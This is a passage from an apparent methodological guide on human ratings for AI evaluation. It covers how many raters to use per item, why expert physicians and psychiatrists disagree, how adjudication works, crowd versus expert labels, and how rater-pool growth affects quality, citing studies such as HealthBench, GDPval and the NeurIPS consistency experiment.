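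Some evaluations need to measure how people are divided as well as which side has the majority. Suppose 60% of people call a comment toxic. Model A labels it toxic in 60% of repeated runs, and model B in 95%. Each model's more frequent label matches the majority, so a score based on majority labels gives both a perfect score. Total variation from the human labels, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of label shares, is 0 for A and 0.35 for B.

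A few raters can't accurately measure how a population splits on an item. If 60% of the population would say "toxic", the standard error of the share observed among five raters is 22 percentage points. With ten raters it is 15 points, and with 100 it is 5. Rating more items doesn't improve the estimate for any single item.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, used simulations to find the cheapest way to tell two models apart. They fitted statistical distributions to ratings from four datasets, which Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, describe in a summary for Google Research:

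- Toxicity has 107,620 social media comments and 17,280 raters.
- DICES has 350 chatbot conversations, which 123 raters judged for safety.
- D3code has 4,554 items, which 4,309 raters from 21 countries judged for offensiveness.
- Jobs has 2,000 tweets about work, with five raters each and three questions per tweet.

The team simulated a pool of raters and two models from each distribution. The better model's answers followed the raters' distribution, while the other model's answers had random errors added. The team varied the budget from 100 to 50,000 ratings and K from 1 to 500, and checked when a significance test could identify the better model.

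The next table comes from the paper's first version and covers a case with a fairly large gap between the models. It gives the smallest budget that worked and the K that gave the clearest result at that budget.

| Data | Majority-label accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 ratings, K = 1 | 1,000 ratings, K = 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 ratings, K = 1 | 500 ratings, K = 80 |
| D3code | 2,500 ratings, K = 2 | 1,000 ratings, K = 140 |
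| Jobs, question 1 | 250 ratings, K = 1 | 250 ratings, K = 40 |
| Jobs, question 3 | 500 ratings, K = 100 | 250 ratings, K = 240 |

For accuracy against the majority label, more items were usually better than more raters per item. One reason is that with many raters and many runs of each model, even the worse model's most common answer tends to match the majority, so the difference between the models disappears. The exception was the third Jobs question, which has 12 possible labels. For total variation, many raters on few items worked best. Korn and Welty conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, that evaluations often need more than ten, and that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if developers divide them well.

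The general pattern is convincing, but the largest values of K are a poor guide for real projects. With 240 raters per item, a budget of 250 ratings covers one tweet. That can work in the simulation because the worse model's errors are random, so almost any item can reveal them. A real model may do well on most topics and badly on one, and a handful of items could miss the problem. The simulation also gives each model K answers per item, so some of the benefit of a larger K may come from running the models more often, which is far cheaper than hiring raters. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test other kinds of error or validate the results with newly collected ratings, which their lab could not afford.

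The same research group found a similar pattern for numerical scales. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) compared measures of how closely a model's scores match human scores. With the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between model and human scores, a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item. When they instead counted the items on which each model came closer to the human average, adding items helped more than adding raters. Extra raters do less to stabilise this count because new ratings can change a model's error without changing which model is closer. For example, if two models' errors on an item are 0.10 and 0.12, and new ratings change the first to 0.11, the average error changes but the first model is still closer.

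Their 25,000 ratings are far more than the 1,000 that Korn and Welty suggest, partly because the simulated models were more alike. A developer who expects a small improvement between two versions of a model should plan for 25,000.

### Raters who judge many items

These simulations treat ratings of different items as independent, as if each rater saw only one. Real raters judge many items and bring the same strictness to all of them. If the same K people rate every item, the variance of the average score is

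$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{strictness}}}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{NK}$$

More items don't reduce the middle term, which comes from differences in raters' strictness. If strictness has a standard deviation of half a point, a panel of five leaves an uncertainty of 0.22 points in the average score, however many items they judge. A larger pool reduces this uncertainty even when K is small. If 100 raters share the items equally, with one rating per item, it falls to 0.05 points. It also largely cancels out when the same people rate both models.

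In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (May 2026) compared keeping each rater's judgements together with drawing new raters for each item. They could do this with DICES because every rater judged every conversation, so they could draw a rater at random and keep all of that person's ratings. Keeping the ratings together raised the best K for mean absolute error from 40 to 100, the highest value they tried. In the Toxicity data, where the same people had rated batches of 20 comments, accounting for the batches raised the best K from 9 to 20 and the necessary budget from 500 to 1,000 ratings. For majority-label accuracy, the best K stayed at 1, but the budget rose from 500 to 2,500.

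This follow-up also weakens the rule that accuracy requires more items. The best K for accuracy was 1 on Toxicity, but 40 on DICES and 100 on D3code. These figures are for a large difference between models, with 30% of the worse model's responses randomly altered. When 20% were altered and DICES raters' judgements were kept together, accuracy could not distinguish the models even with 50,000 ratings.

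The results for translation and toxicity differ mainly because the evaluations had different aims. The translation study averaged scores over many documents to rank systems, so errors on single documents could cancel out. The toxicity and safety simulations often compared each item's spread of human opinion with the model's, which requires many raters per item. The type of rater matters too, because professional translators with detailed guidelines probably differ less in strictness than people from 21 countries judging what is offensive.

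### What the next label adds

In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (October 2026), Wen, Zhang and Tan measured the value of extra labels on real data. They used three collections of dialogue in which three people had labelled the emotion in each utterance. They hid one person's label and predicted it first from the overall frequency of each label, then with one other person's label, and then with both. The table shows how much each extra label raised the predicted probability of the hidden label, taking the geometric mean across utterances.

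| Dataset | First label | Second label |
|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | 79% | 25% |
| M3ED | 78% | 20% |
| EmoWOZ | 20% | 7% |

The second extra label added 32% to 38% as much reliability as the first on the team's logarithmic scale. The experiment didn't measure accuracy, and with only three raters per utterance, it can't show what a third extra label would add.

Some items need fewer ratings than others. If a developer wants the majority of three, the third rater is unnecessary whenever the first two agree. With raters who are right 70% of the time, skipping the third rater in those cases gives the same 78% accuracy as always using three, with an average of 2.4 ratings per item. For a majority of five, stopping as soon as one label has three votes reduces the average to 3.9.

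*Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) describes two more general approaches. A developer can collect labels on each item until confidence in the combined label passes a threshold, with a cap per item so that a few hard items don't consume the budget. This suits data that arrives continuously or is too large to label in full. For smaller datasets, a developer can label every item once and then spend the rest of the budget on whichever item's label is most uncertain.

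Stopping early is a poor way to measure the spread of opinion. If people split 70–30 on an item, the first two raters will agree 58% of the time, making the item look unanimous. Giving some items more raters than others also requires some way to predict which items will benefit. When Wen and colleagues used emotion labels to forecast reactions to the next utterance, giving some utterances more labels than others improved the forecasts on IEMOCAP and M3ED but not on EmoWOZ.

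### Choosing K from a pilot

A small pilot can replace the habit of using three raters for everything. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026), in *PainterBench*, a benchmark of drawings by AI models, wanted average creativity ratings with a reliability of at least 0.75. They rearranged the Spearman–Brown formula to find the smallest K that reaches a target $\rho^*$:

$$K = \left\lceil \frac{\rho^*(1-\rho_1)}{\rho_1(1-\rho^*)} \right\rceil$$

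The brackets mean rounding up. Their pilot of 30 drawings gave a single-rater reliability of 0.33, which meant they needed seven raters per drawing. Because 30 drawings give only a rough estimate, they used the lower end of the estimate's confidence interval, 0.21, and hired twelve raters per drawing.

In the full study, the averages reached a reliability of 0.80, which implies about 0.25 for a single rating. Seven raters would have reached only about 0.70 and missed the target. The number of raters needed depends heavily on the target. At a single-rater reliability of 0.21, a target of 0.90 would need 34 raters.

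A developer can adapt this method to other projects:

1. Decide what the ratings are for. To compare models' average scores, start with one rater per item and have the same person rate every model's answer. To measure the spread of opinion, plan for more than ten. The remaining steps are for projects that need a dependable label or score for each item.
2. Draw at least 30 items from the real mix of work and have ten or more people from the intended pool rate each one independently. At $14 per judgement, 300 expert ratings cost $4,200. One unnecessary rater on each of 40,000 items would cost $560,000.
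3. For numerical scores, estimate the reliability of a single rating, counting strictness as error if different people will rate different items. Apply the formula at the lower end of the confidence interval.
4. For labels with a correct answer, include gold items. Draw random panels of three, five, seven and nine from the pilot raters and see how often each size of panel is right. This takes shared mistakes into account without any assumption about independence. It needs more than 30 items, because even with 100 gold items, a measured accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points.
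5. If accuracy levels off below the required standard, rewrite the instructions or recruit raters with different expertise, since a larger K won't help.
6. Repeat the calculation after the first full batch, because both the raters and the items may differ from those in the pilot.

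## Why qualified experts still disagree

Adding raters averages out random error, but qualified experts also disagree for reasons that averaging can't remove. If two physicians disagree about an answer to the warfarin question, their disagreement has at least six possible explanations, and each requires a different remedy.

| Source of the split | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Careless error | A tired rater skims past the false claim about taking ibuprofen with food | Checks and second readers |
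| Steady strictness | One physician fails more answers than colleagues do, whatever the topic | Calibration, or adjusting that physician's scores |
| Case-by-case judgement | Two equally strict physicians weigh this patient's bleeding risk differently | More raters per item |
| Missing information | The question doesn't give the user's age or other medicines | Adding the facts |
| Vague criterion | "Gives appropriate safety advice" | Naming the advice |
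| Different values | One physician wants a flat prohibition, another wants to leave the choice to the patient | A decision by the developer |

Researchers can rarely tell from a single disagreement why experts differed, so they look for patterns across many ratings. Borgohain and Mariathas did this in February 2026 with the physician ratings in HealthBench.

### What explains the splits in HealthBench

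The 186 HealthBench physicians made 60,896 judgements on 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion. They marked 77% of the labels "met" and split on 22.5% of the cases. Borgohain and Mariathas modelled each label as an overall average plus an adjustment for the physician, an adjustment for the criterion and a remainder:

$$y = \mu + u_{\text{physician}} + v_{\text{criterion}} + \varepsilon$$

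| Term | Variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Left over | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physician term measures consistent differences in strictness between physicians, and it is small. A physician one standard deviation stricter than average would mark about 7 percentage points fewer criteria as met. The criterion term is larger, but it mostly reflects that some criteria are harder for AI models to meet than others, which physicians can agree on. When the researchers modelled whether physicians disagreed, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation.

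Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% to case-by-case differences in judgement and to physicians' own inconsistency. But their model has no term for the individual case, so the remainder also includes real differences between answers, which both physicians may see.

Two physicians judging the same case disagree about 22% of the time, which allows a rough correction. For yes-or-no labels, the variance within a case is half that rate, or 0.11, which is 61% of the total variance. Subtracting the 2.4% for strictness leaves about 59% for disagreement specific to the case, still by far the largest part. The rest of the remainder, about 23% of the total, comes from real differences between answers.

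Replacing raters would therefore do little to reduce disagreement here. When the researchers removed the votes of seven physicians with outlying habits, the split rate fell by 0.06 percentage points. The result could be very different in a pool that includes people who click at random.

Missing information mattered much more. Physicians in a separate consensus process had tagged some of the prompts by type of uncertainty, which allowed a comparison across 8,526 cases.

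| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Split rate | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (baseline) |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

The odds of a split are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 28% rate gives odds of 0.39 and a 13.2% rate gives odds of 0.15. Genuine ambiguity had no measurable effect, although the interval doesn't rule out a modest one. Perhaps physicians who disagree about the best treatment can still agree on whether an answer states that the evidence is mixed.

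This makes rewriting items more promising than replacing raters. If filling the gaps lowered the split rate in the affected cases from 28% to 13.2%, the rate across all 8,526 cases would fall from 19% to 13%, a reduction of almost a third. That assumes the gaps caused the extra splits. The study didn't test this by filling them in and asking physicians again. Even then, most splits would remain, and the tags explain only about 3% of the variation in which cases split.

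Adding the missing facts also makes questions less realistic, because real users leave them out. A benchmark that always supplies the user's age can't test whether a model asks for it. A developer could instead leave such questions unchanged and tell raters how a good answer should handle the missing age.

Rewording the criteria looks less useful, at least in this dataset. Criteria that called for a value judgement produced more splits than factual ones, but wording explained only about 1% of the variation. The researchers used AI models to classify the criteria, and the models' classifications agreed only moderately. The researchers also couldn't predict splits well from the text. Their best attempt scored 0.58, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, so a developer couldn't use it to decide which items need extra physicians.

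### What two ratings per case can't show

In HealthBench, 94.1% of cases had exactly two raters, so almost every disagreement was one physician against another, with no majority to suggest which of them was unusual.

Different patterns of opinion could produce the same split rate. If every case divided the profession 87 to 13, two randomly chosen physicians would disagree about 22.5% of the time. They would disagree just as often if 45% of cases divided the profession evenly and everyone agreed on the rest. Extra raters would settle most cases in the first situation, but almost none of the disputed cases in the second.

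No physician judged the same case twice, so nobody can tell whether a rating reflects a physician's considered view or a momentary one. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study by Jackson and colleagues in which pathologists reread breast biopsies. On cases of atypia, a borderline abnormality, the pathologists matched their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. If physicians rating chatbots are similarly inconsistent, much of the apparent disagreement between experts comes from individual experts varying in their own judgments. Asking some physicians to rate the same cases again a few weeks later would measure this at little expense.

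### Strictness that comes from a different standard

Raters can differ much more when they judge broad qualities. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI answers to invented mental health questions. After a 90-minute calibration session, they scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The reliability of a single rating, measured by the intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.295 for active listening to 0.087 for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers". The psychiatrists disagreed most on answers about hallucinations and suicide, and least on answers about ADHD.

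One psychiatrist's scores for boundaries averaged 3.8, while another's averaged 2.1. The stricter psychiatrist scored 332 of the 360 answers a 2, and explained in an interview that an answer earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. The more lenient psychiatrist was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

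Krippendorff's alpha for this quality was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues describe as worse than chance. The gap in strictness could make alpha negative even if the psychiatrists didn't rank any answers in opposite orders. For example, if three raters each give every answer the same score, but their scores differ from one another, alpha is negative even though no rater ranks one answer above another.

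Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold incompatible values, which better measurement can't reconcile. The interviews support that, but a clearer rubric would still have helped. Raters would rarely disagree on a factual question, such as whether an answer tells the user that it comes from an AI. The developer can decide once whether it should, instead of leaving each rater to make that value judgement 360 times. Narrow criteria may be one reason why strictness matters so little in HealthBench by comparison. Another possible reason for the contrast is that Jafari and colleagues deliberately chose psychiatrists with different backgrounds. A sample of three is also too small to show how common each view is.

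### Agreement in other expert groups

Disagreement is also common outside medicine. For *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark of work tasks from 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals to compare unlabelled pieces of work from their own field, such as legal documents or spreadsheets. The professionals agreed with each other 71% of the time, counting a tie against a definite choice as half an agreement. Choosing by coin flip, with no ties, would produce 50% agreement.

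Experts rated 89% of the tasks as well specified, so unclear instructions can't explain most of the disagreement. But each verdict combined accuracy with style, layout and relevance, which two professionals can weigh differently. Agreement was higher on work from weaker models, which was easier to tell apart from human work. HealthBench physicians also agreed most on clearly good or bad answers, though this is partly because an answer that nearly everyone passes leaves little room for a split. If the pattern holds, experts will agree less as models improve.

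Each GDPval comparison took over an hour on average. Three graders judged each of a model's three attempts at each of the 220 public tasks, which comes to 1,980 comparisons per model. At Mercor's advertised average of $86 an hour, that would cost at least $170,000 per model if graders did each comparison separately. At that cost, a developer can't simply add raters until every dispute is settled.

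In *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese medical benchmark, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared two groups of physicians on the same 82,500 decisions about whether an answer met a criterion. One group had 90 physicians, 80 of them residents (doctors still in specialist training), and the other had 45 physicians who were more senior. Each group supplied one label per decision, so the study compared pairs of individual labels rather than the verdicts of two large panels.

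The groups were almost equally strict overall, marking 51% and 54% of criteria as met. Their agreement, measured by macro-F1, ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on which AI model had written the answers. Macro-F1 averages the match on "met" and "unmet" labels, and it is close to percent agreement when the labels are this balanced. The average of 0.772 implies a kappa of roughly 0.54. HealthBench physicians agree about as often, but their kappa is only about 0.38 because 77% of their labels are "met".

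Physicians often agreed least on answers that sounded plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. One physician may credit an answer that implies the right advice while another wants it spelled out, and a criterion that begins "states explicitly" would settle that. Different physicians labelled different models' answers, though, so some of the variation between models may come from differences between the physicians.

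### How adjudication works

Most projects don't leave disputed items as they are. A full adjudication process has five steps:

1. Two raters judge the item independently.
2. If they agree, their label stands and usually nobody checks it again.
3. If they disagree, they discuss the item or pass it to someone more senior. For *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark of AI tutors, pairs of raters talked first, and a senior researcher decided whatever they couldn't resolve.
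4. The adjudicator goes back to the evidence. For *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior haematologist reread the same patient records that the original raters had used, with the same cut-off date.
5. The adjudicator records a label and the reason for the split. The haematologist noted, for example, whether a rater's mistake would have changed a clinical decision. If the haematologist couldn't answer either, the item left the dataset.

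Methods for resolving disagreements vary widely. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 167 sets of eye images and found group discussion, majority votes, senior arbiters, and repeated review until everyone agreed. Readers can therefore infer little about how a dataset's labels were chosen from its description as "adjudicated".

Adjudication works best when one rater has overlooked something that another can point to. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), which examined linguistic labelling by trainee linguists, attributes such lapses partly to tiredness and lack of interest. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) measured how much raters miss in medical chatbot answers. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers first checked the answers for factual errors, section by section. Medical experts and fact checkers then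 reviewed the sections where those raters disagreed, along with others that an AI model had flagged. Individual raters in the first round had caught only about 20% of the errors that the reviewers confirmed.

That figure somewhat overstates how careless the first raters were, because reviewers sometimes counted faults that those raters were told to ignore, such as bad citations. It still shows a weakness in the second step above. Only the AI model flagged 389 of the 834 sections under review, so a process that reviewed only disagreements between people would have missed them.

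When two reviewers judged the same section, medical experts disagreed with each other on 19% of sections and fact checkers on 33%. These sections were already disputed, so the rates don't apply to ordinary text. But a project that hired only one reviewer per section would never have discovered the disagreement.

### When adjudication hides a split

Suppose 60% of qualified physicians would say that an answer meets a criterion and 40% would say it doesn't, with no further evidence to find. If two physicians judge it and a third decides when they split, the final label will be "met" 65% of the time. If the developer repeated the process with new physicians, the two final labels would match only 54% of the time, so a label that looks settled depends mostly on which physicians were assigned.

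The choice of adjudicator matters even when the adjudicator can see all the votes. *AcuityBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models judge medical urgency, gave GPT-5.4 the physicians' conflicting ratings on ambiguous cases. In 165 of these cases, one rating had more votes than any other, and the model chose a different rating in 77 of them. Its choices may have been sound, but these cases have no agreed answer to check them against.

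A psychiatrist in Jafari and colleagues' study said, "There's no blood test for a good response." The researchers argue that psychiatrists who talk until they agree may be measuring group conformity, and that settling a dispute over values requires someone to give up a defensible position.

Discussion can still help by revealing a missed fact or an ambiguous word. To limit the pressure to conform, a developer can collect written reasons before anyone talks, have the panel discuss only the evidence and the wording, and then take a second vote in private. When new evidence changes votes, the panel has corrected a mistake. If the panel remains split, the developer should record the disagreement and name the rule or person that chose any final label.

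### Whether disagreement is information

Many researchers argue that reducing raters' judgments to a single label discards useful evidence. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied pairs of chatbot answers where raters disagreed about which was better. In their sample from HelpSteer2, length played a part in 44% of the disagreements, formatting in 32%, errors in an answer in 24% and an unclear request in 22%. The researchers inferred these causes by reading the answers, and a disagreement could have more than one. Most of the causes are matters of taste or interpretation, and a developer who treats such disagreements as noise will train a model to suit one group of users.

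Choosing one winner can also discard answers that most people would accept. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark answers to locally sensitive questions as acceptable or not. Three people judged three answers to each of 107 prompts, and on 79% of prompts, at least two people accepted more than one answer. This is weaker evidence of competing viewpoints than it seems, because participants accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would have produced about the same result (80% of prompts). The study does show that asking which answer is best differs from asking which are acceptable, since an answer can be acceptable without being chosen as the best.

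Some disagreements between raters don't reflect real differences in preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on decades of survey research showing that people sometimes give answers without holding a stable opinion. Raters may also interpret the same word differently. For example, "helpful" may mean informative to one and comforting to another. Treating their ratings as competing preferences would then preserve a flaw in the question. When the team removed the least consistent raters from one or both of its two datasets, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts.

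In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students judge the same answers twice, once by scoring each answer and once by choosing between pairs. The items that caused disagreement in one format were mostly different from those that did so in the other, with a correlation of only 0.2. Chance would account for some of the mismatch because each item had only two raters, but a disagreement that disappears when the question changes is hard to attribute to differences in human values.

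Training often needs one decision, because a chatbot has to send one reply and a safety filter has to block a message or let it through. A developer can still store every rating and choose a single label for training. The policy for choosing that label is then visible, and others can question or change it. If the dataset keeps only the chosen labels, no one can tell from it how the raters disagreed.

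### A factual error and a question of tone

Suppose three of five physicians accept the claim that a normal dose of ibuprofen with food will do no harm to someone on warfarin, and two reject it. The claim is false, so the label should not preserve their disagreement. Training on the split as if both views were valid would teach the model that dangerous advice is partly acceptable, and a majority vote would label the claim correct. An adjudicator with a drug reference can correct the label. The split still shows that even physicians can miss this error, so the developer should check similar items and could turn this one into a gold item.

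Suppose two answers both warn correctly against ibuprofen. One is a blunt two-sentence instruction, and the other is warmer and says the headache must be unpleasant. Three physicians prefer the blunt answer and two prefer the warm one. No drug reference can settle this, and a senior adjudicator would only add a sixth opinion. The developer should first ask the same physicians again, and then tell them who the user is. If their choices change at random, they had little preference to begin with. If they converge once they know the user is frightened, the original question left out information they needed. If the split persists, the developer should keep it in the data and be open about which tone it chooses as the default, perhaps letting users change it.

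Tone can also affect safety. If the warm answer softens the warning so much that readers might take the ibuprofen anyway, the physicians are partly disagreeing about what readers will do, which the developer can test by asking readers what they would do after each answer. Raters should therefore judge accuracy, clarity of the warning and tone separately, because a single overall preference would mix errors that need correcting with differences in taste.

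## What happens to quality as the pool grows

A larger pool doesn't in itself make ratings worse. A project that grows from 50 raters to 500 will get equally accurate labels if the new raters are as good as the old ones and each item still gets three ratings. In practice, growth usually changes who is in the pool, how much practice each person gets and how closely anyone supervises them. It can also bring in people who know fields that nobody in the original pool understood.

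### When the new raters are weaker

Suppose 50 raters are each right 85% of the time. The developer adds 450 people who are right 65% of the time, and keeps assigning three raters to each item at random. The average accuracy of the pool is now

$$\frac{50 \times 0.85 + 450 \times 0.65}{500} = 0.67$$

By the majority-vote formula, the share of correct labels falls from 94% to 75%. The developer would need about 19 raters per item to get back to 94%. The table shows the same calculation for more and less accurate newcomers.

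| Accuracy of the 450 new raters | Pool average | Majority of three | Raters per item needed for 94% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% | 94% | 3 |
| 75% | 76% | 85% | about 7 |
| 65% | 67% | 75% | about 19 |
| 55% | 58% | 62% | about 90 |

The larger pool still adds some capacity. If everyone does as much work as the original raters did, the project gets ten times as many judgements. At 19 judgements per item, that is enough to label 58% more items at the original accuracy. If the newcomers earn the same rate as the original raters, the developer pays ten times as much in total.

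These figures assume that raters make independent errors. If the newcomers share a misconception, extra raters may never restore the lost accuracy.

The figures also assume that items are assigned to raters at random, but the developer controls the assignment. A developer who knows which raters are strong can send them the hard items or give their votes more weight. At worst, the developer can ignore the newcomers and still get the original output at 94%.

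Some recruits do not try to rate honestly. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises an investigation by the magazine Inc. into "Bulba Experts", a Scale AI programme that was supposed to employ experts in relevant fields to train Google's AI systems. Internal documents covering March 2023 to April 2024 described contributors submitting gibberish, false information and AI-generated reasoning. A former manager told Inc. that clients required certain degrees but nobody verified them, and that the company once assigned 800 spammers to the manager's team. Some of those the company caught came back by disguising their location.

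A Scale AI spokesperson told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company's safeguards caught spam before clients received any work. Neither account gives the share of delivered work that was spam, so the damage to Google's data is unknown. If 10% of ratings came from people choosing at random and the rest were right 85% of the time, a majority vote of three raters would be right on 91% of items. If 30% were random, the vote would be right on 84%. Spammers who all paste answers from the same chatbot could do more harm because they would make the same mistakes.

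The case also shows why the number of experts a vendor has signed up is poor evidence of quality. That number is useful only if the vendor has checked the experts' qualifications and work.

### Practice, instructions and field coverage

Spreading the same work over more people leaves each with less practice. A project that needs 30,000 judgements gets 600 from each of 50 raters, but only 60 from each of 500.

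In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) tracked two experienced annotators as they labelled 924 sentences from German restaurant reviews. The annotators marked each opinion, its topic and the exact words that named what the reviewer was judging. They worked in five batches of about 185 sentences and discussed their disagreements after each. Their agreement, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 63 in the first batch to 76 in the third and 77 in the last. Someone who labelled only 60 sentences would have stopped a third of the way through the first batch, before any discussion.

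Practice was not the only cause, because the pair also refined the guidelines as they went, and the later sentences may have been easier. When the researchers compared only topics and sentiment, agreement started at 84, peaked at 90 and ended at 86. The annotators seem to have learned mainly to mark the same words, so simple judgements may need much less practice.

Separate groups can also read the same instructions differently. In the same study, a group of three students labelled each batch of 200 sentences for topic and sentiment. Agreement was between 82 and 85 in three batches but only about 51 in the other two. Two students had marked every topic that a sentence didn't mention as "neutral" instead of leaving it blank. The figures would fit one such student in each of the two low-agreement groups, where the other two members could outvote them. If both had been in the same group, they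 would have outvoted the third member.

Two annotators who talk after every batch will soon discover a misreading like this, but hundreds who never meet may not, especially if they train in separate groups. Agreement can then be high within each batch even though the batches follow different rules. Giving all groups some of the same items would expose the difference.

Covering more specialties can outweigh all these losses. Suppose 50 physicians are right 85% of the time within their own specialties and 55% of the time outside them, and 60% of the items fall within their specialties. A majority vote of three physicians is right on 79% of items. The developer then recruits physicians from the missing specialties and sends every item to physicians in its specialty. Even if average accuracy within a specialty drops to 80%, a majority vote of three is right on 90% of items. As with the cardiologists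 and dermatologists in the earlier example, the gain depends on sending items to the right specialists.

### Experts and crowds on the same items

Adding crowd workers is the cheapest way to enlarge an expert pool. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, August 2026) measured how much labels depend on whether crowd workers or experts provide them. Its main dataset, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons between answers from six AI models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each comparison.

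Each group had only two raters, so a split left no majority, and the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of items. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 items where each pair was unanimous. The experts and crowd workers gave different labels on 23.6% of these, including cases where one pair called a tie, and named opposite winners on 9.2%. In a second dataset, MT-Bench, the benchmark's creators and outside experts named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 unanimous items.

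Some of the 9.2% is ordinary noise rather than a difference between experts and crowds, because two pairs of raters from the same pool would also contradict each other occasionally. If every rater had an 82% chance of choosing the better answer, two pairs would both be unanimous on 49.7% of items and would unanimously choose opposite answers on 4.4%. That is a reversal rate of about 9% among the unanimous items, even with no difference between the pools. MultiPref has only one pair of each kind per item, so it can't show how much of the 9.2% is noise.

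Jha describes 9.2% as a minimum because unanimous items tend to be easier. But across the whole dataset, the rate is 2.5% if researchers count every split pair as a tie and 29.8% under another rule for splits.

Despite these reversals, the expert and crowd labels produced the same ranking of the six models. A ranking averages thousands of comparisons, so reversals in favour of a model largely cancel those against it. Switching from experts to crowd workers changed no model's win rate by more than 2.8 percentage points, while the average gap between neighbouring models was 4 points.

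A longer ranking is more fragile because it packs more models into the same range. Jha estimated that the change in the gap between two models has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. If the models are evenly spaced $g$ points apart, the chance that a given pair of neighbours changes places is

$$P(\text{swap}) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{g}{2.6}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

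| Models in the ranking | Gap between neighbours | Chance that a given pair swaps | Chance of at least one swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | 99.97% |

The exact probabilities are less certain than the trend. Jha checked the method by repeatedly resampling the MultiPref items, and the six-model ranking changed 28% of the time, matching the table. But the real models were unevenly spaced, with gaps from 0.8 to 11.1 points. The same formula gives about 62% for those gaps, so the match looks partly coincidental. A single swap between neighbours matters a lot to a developer choosing between two versions one point apart, but little to someone reading a list of twenty models.

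Jha also tested three AI models as judges and found that all of them agreed with the crowd's labels more often than with the experts'. On items where a judge gave the same verdict with the answers in either order, the gap was 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. Across all items it was between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and for two of the judges it was no longer clearly different from zero. The cause is unknown. Jha suggests, but has not tested, that the judges learned from preference data that came mostly from crowd workers. Developers who report that a model grader "agrees with humans" should specify whether those humans were experts or crowd workers.

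Crowd workers agreed much more closely with an expert in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, by Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), a study of hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. One expert relabelled 120 comments without seeing the crowd's answers and agreed with the crowd majority on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. The expert also agreed with individual workers (average kappa 0.65) more than the workers agreed with one another (0.47).

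One likely reason for the contrast is that the two projects asked raters different kinds of questions. Hakimi and colleagues asked whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and if so, whether it portrayed these groups negatively. In an early pilot with a single broad question, the crowd's kappa was only 0.175. MultiPref's raters decided which of two chatbot answers was better overall, which leaves more room for experts and crowd workers to value different things. The TikTok project also kept only the six workers who passed a qualification stage, and at least three of them judged each comment in the test set. However, its 88.3% result is less precise, with a margin of error of about 6 points based on 120 comments, and a second expert might have disagreed with the first.

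The restaurant reviews suggest that task difficulty matters too. Donhauser and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on labels from each group. When the model only had to identify topics and sentiment, it scored 85.6 with crowd labels and 86.4 with expert labels. When it also had to find the exact words, it scored 65.5 with crowd labels and 71.5 with expert labels.

### What growth did to conference peer review

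Machine learning conferences offer a longer record of what happens when an expert pool grows quickly. Their reviewers score papers instead of chatbot answers and discuss the scores before a decision, but conferences face the same problems of recruitment and consistency.

In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, sent a sample of papers to two independent committees. The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment after annual submissions had grown more than fivefold. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

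| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Committees reached different decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Expected if both committees chose at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

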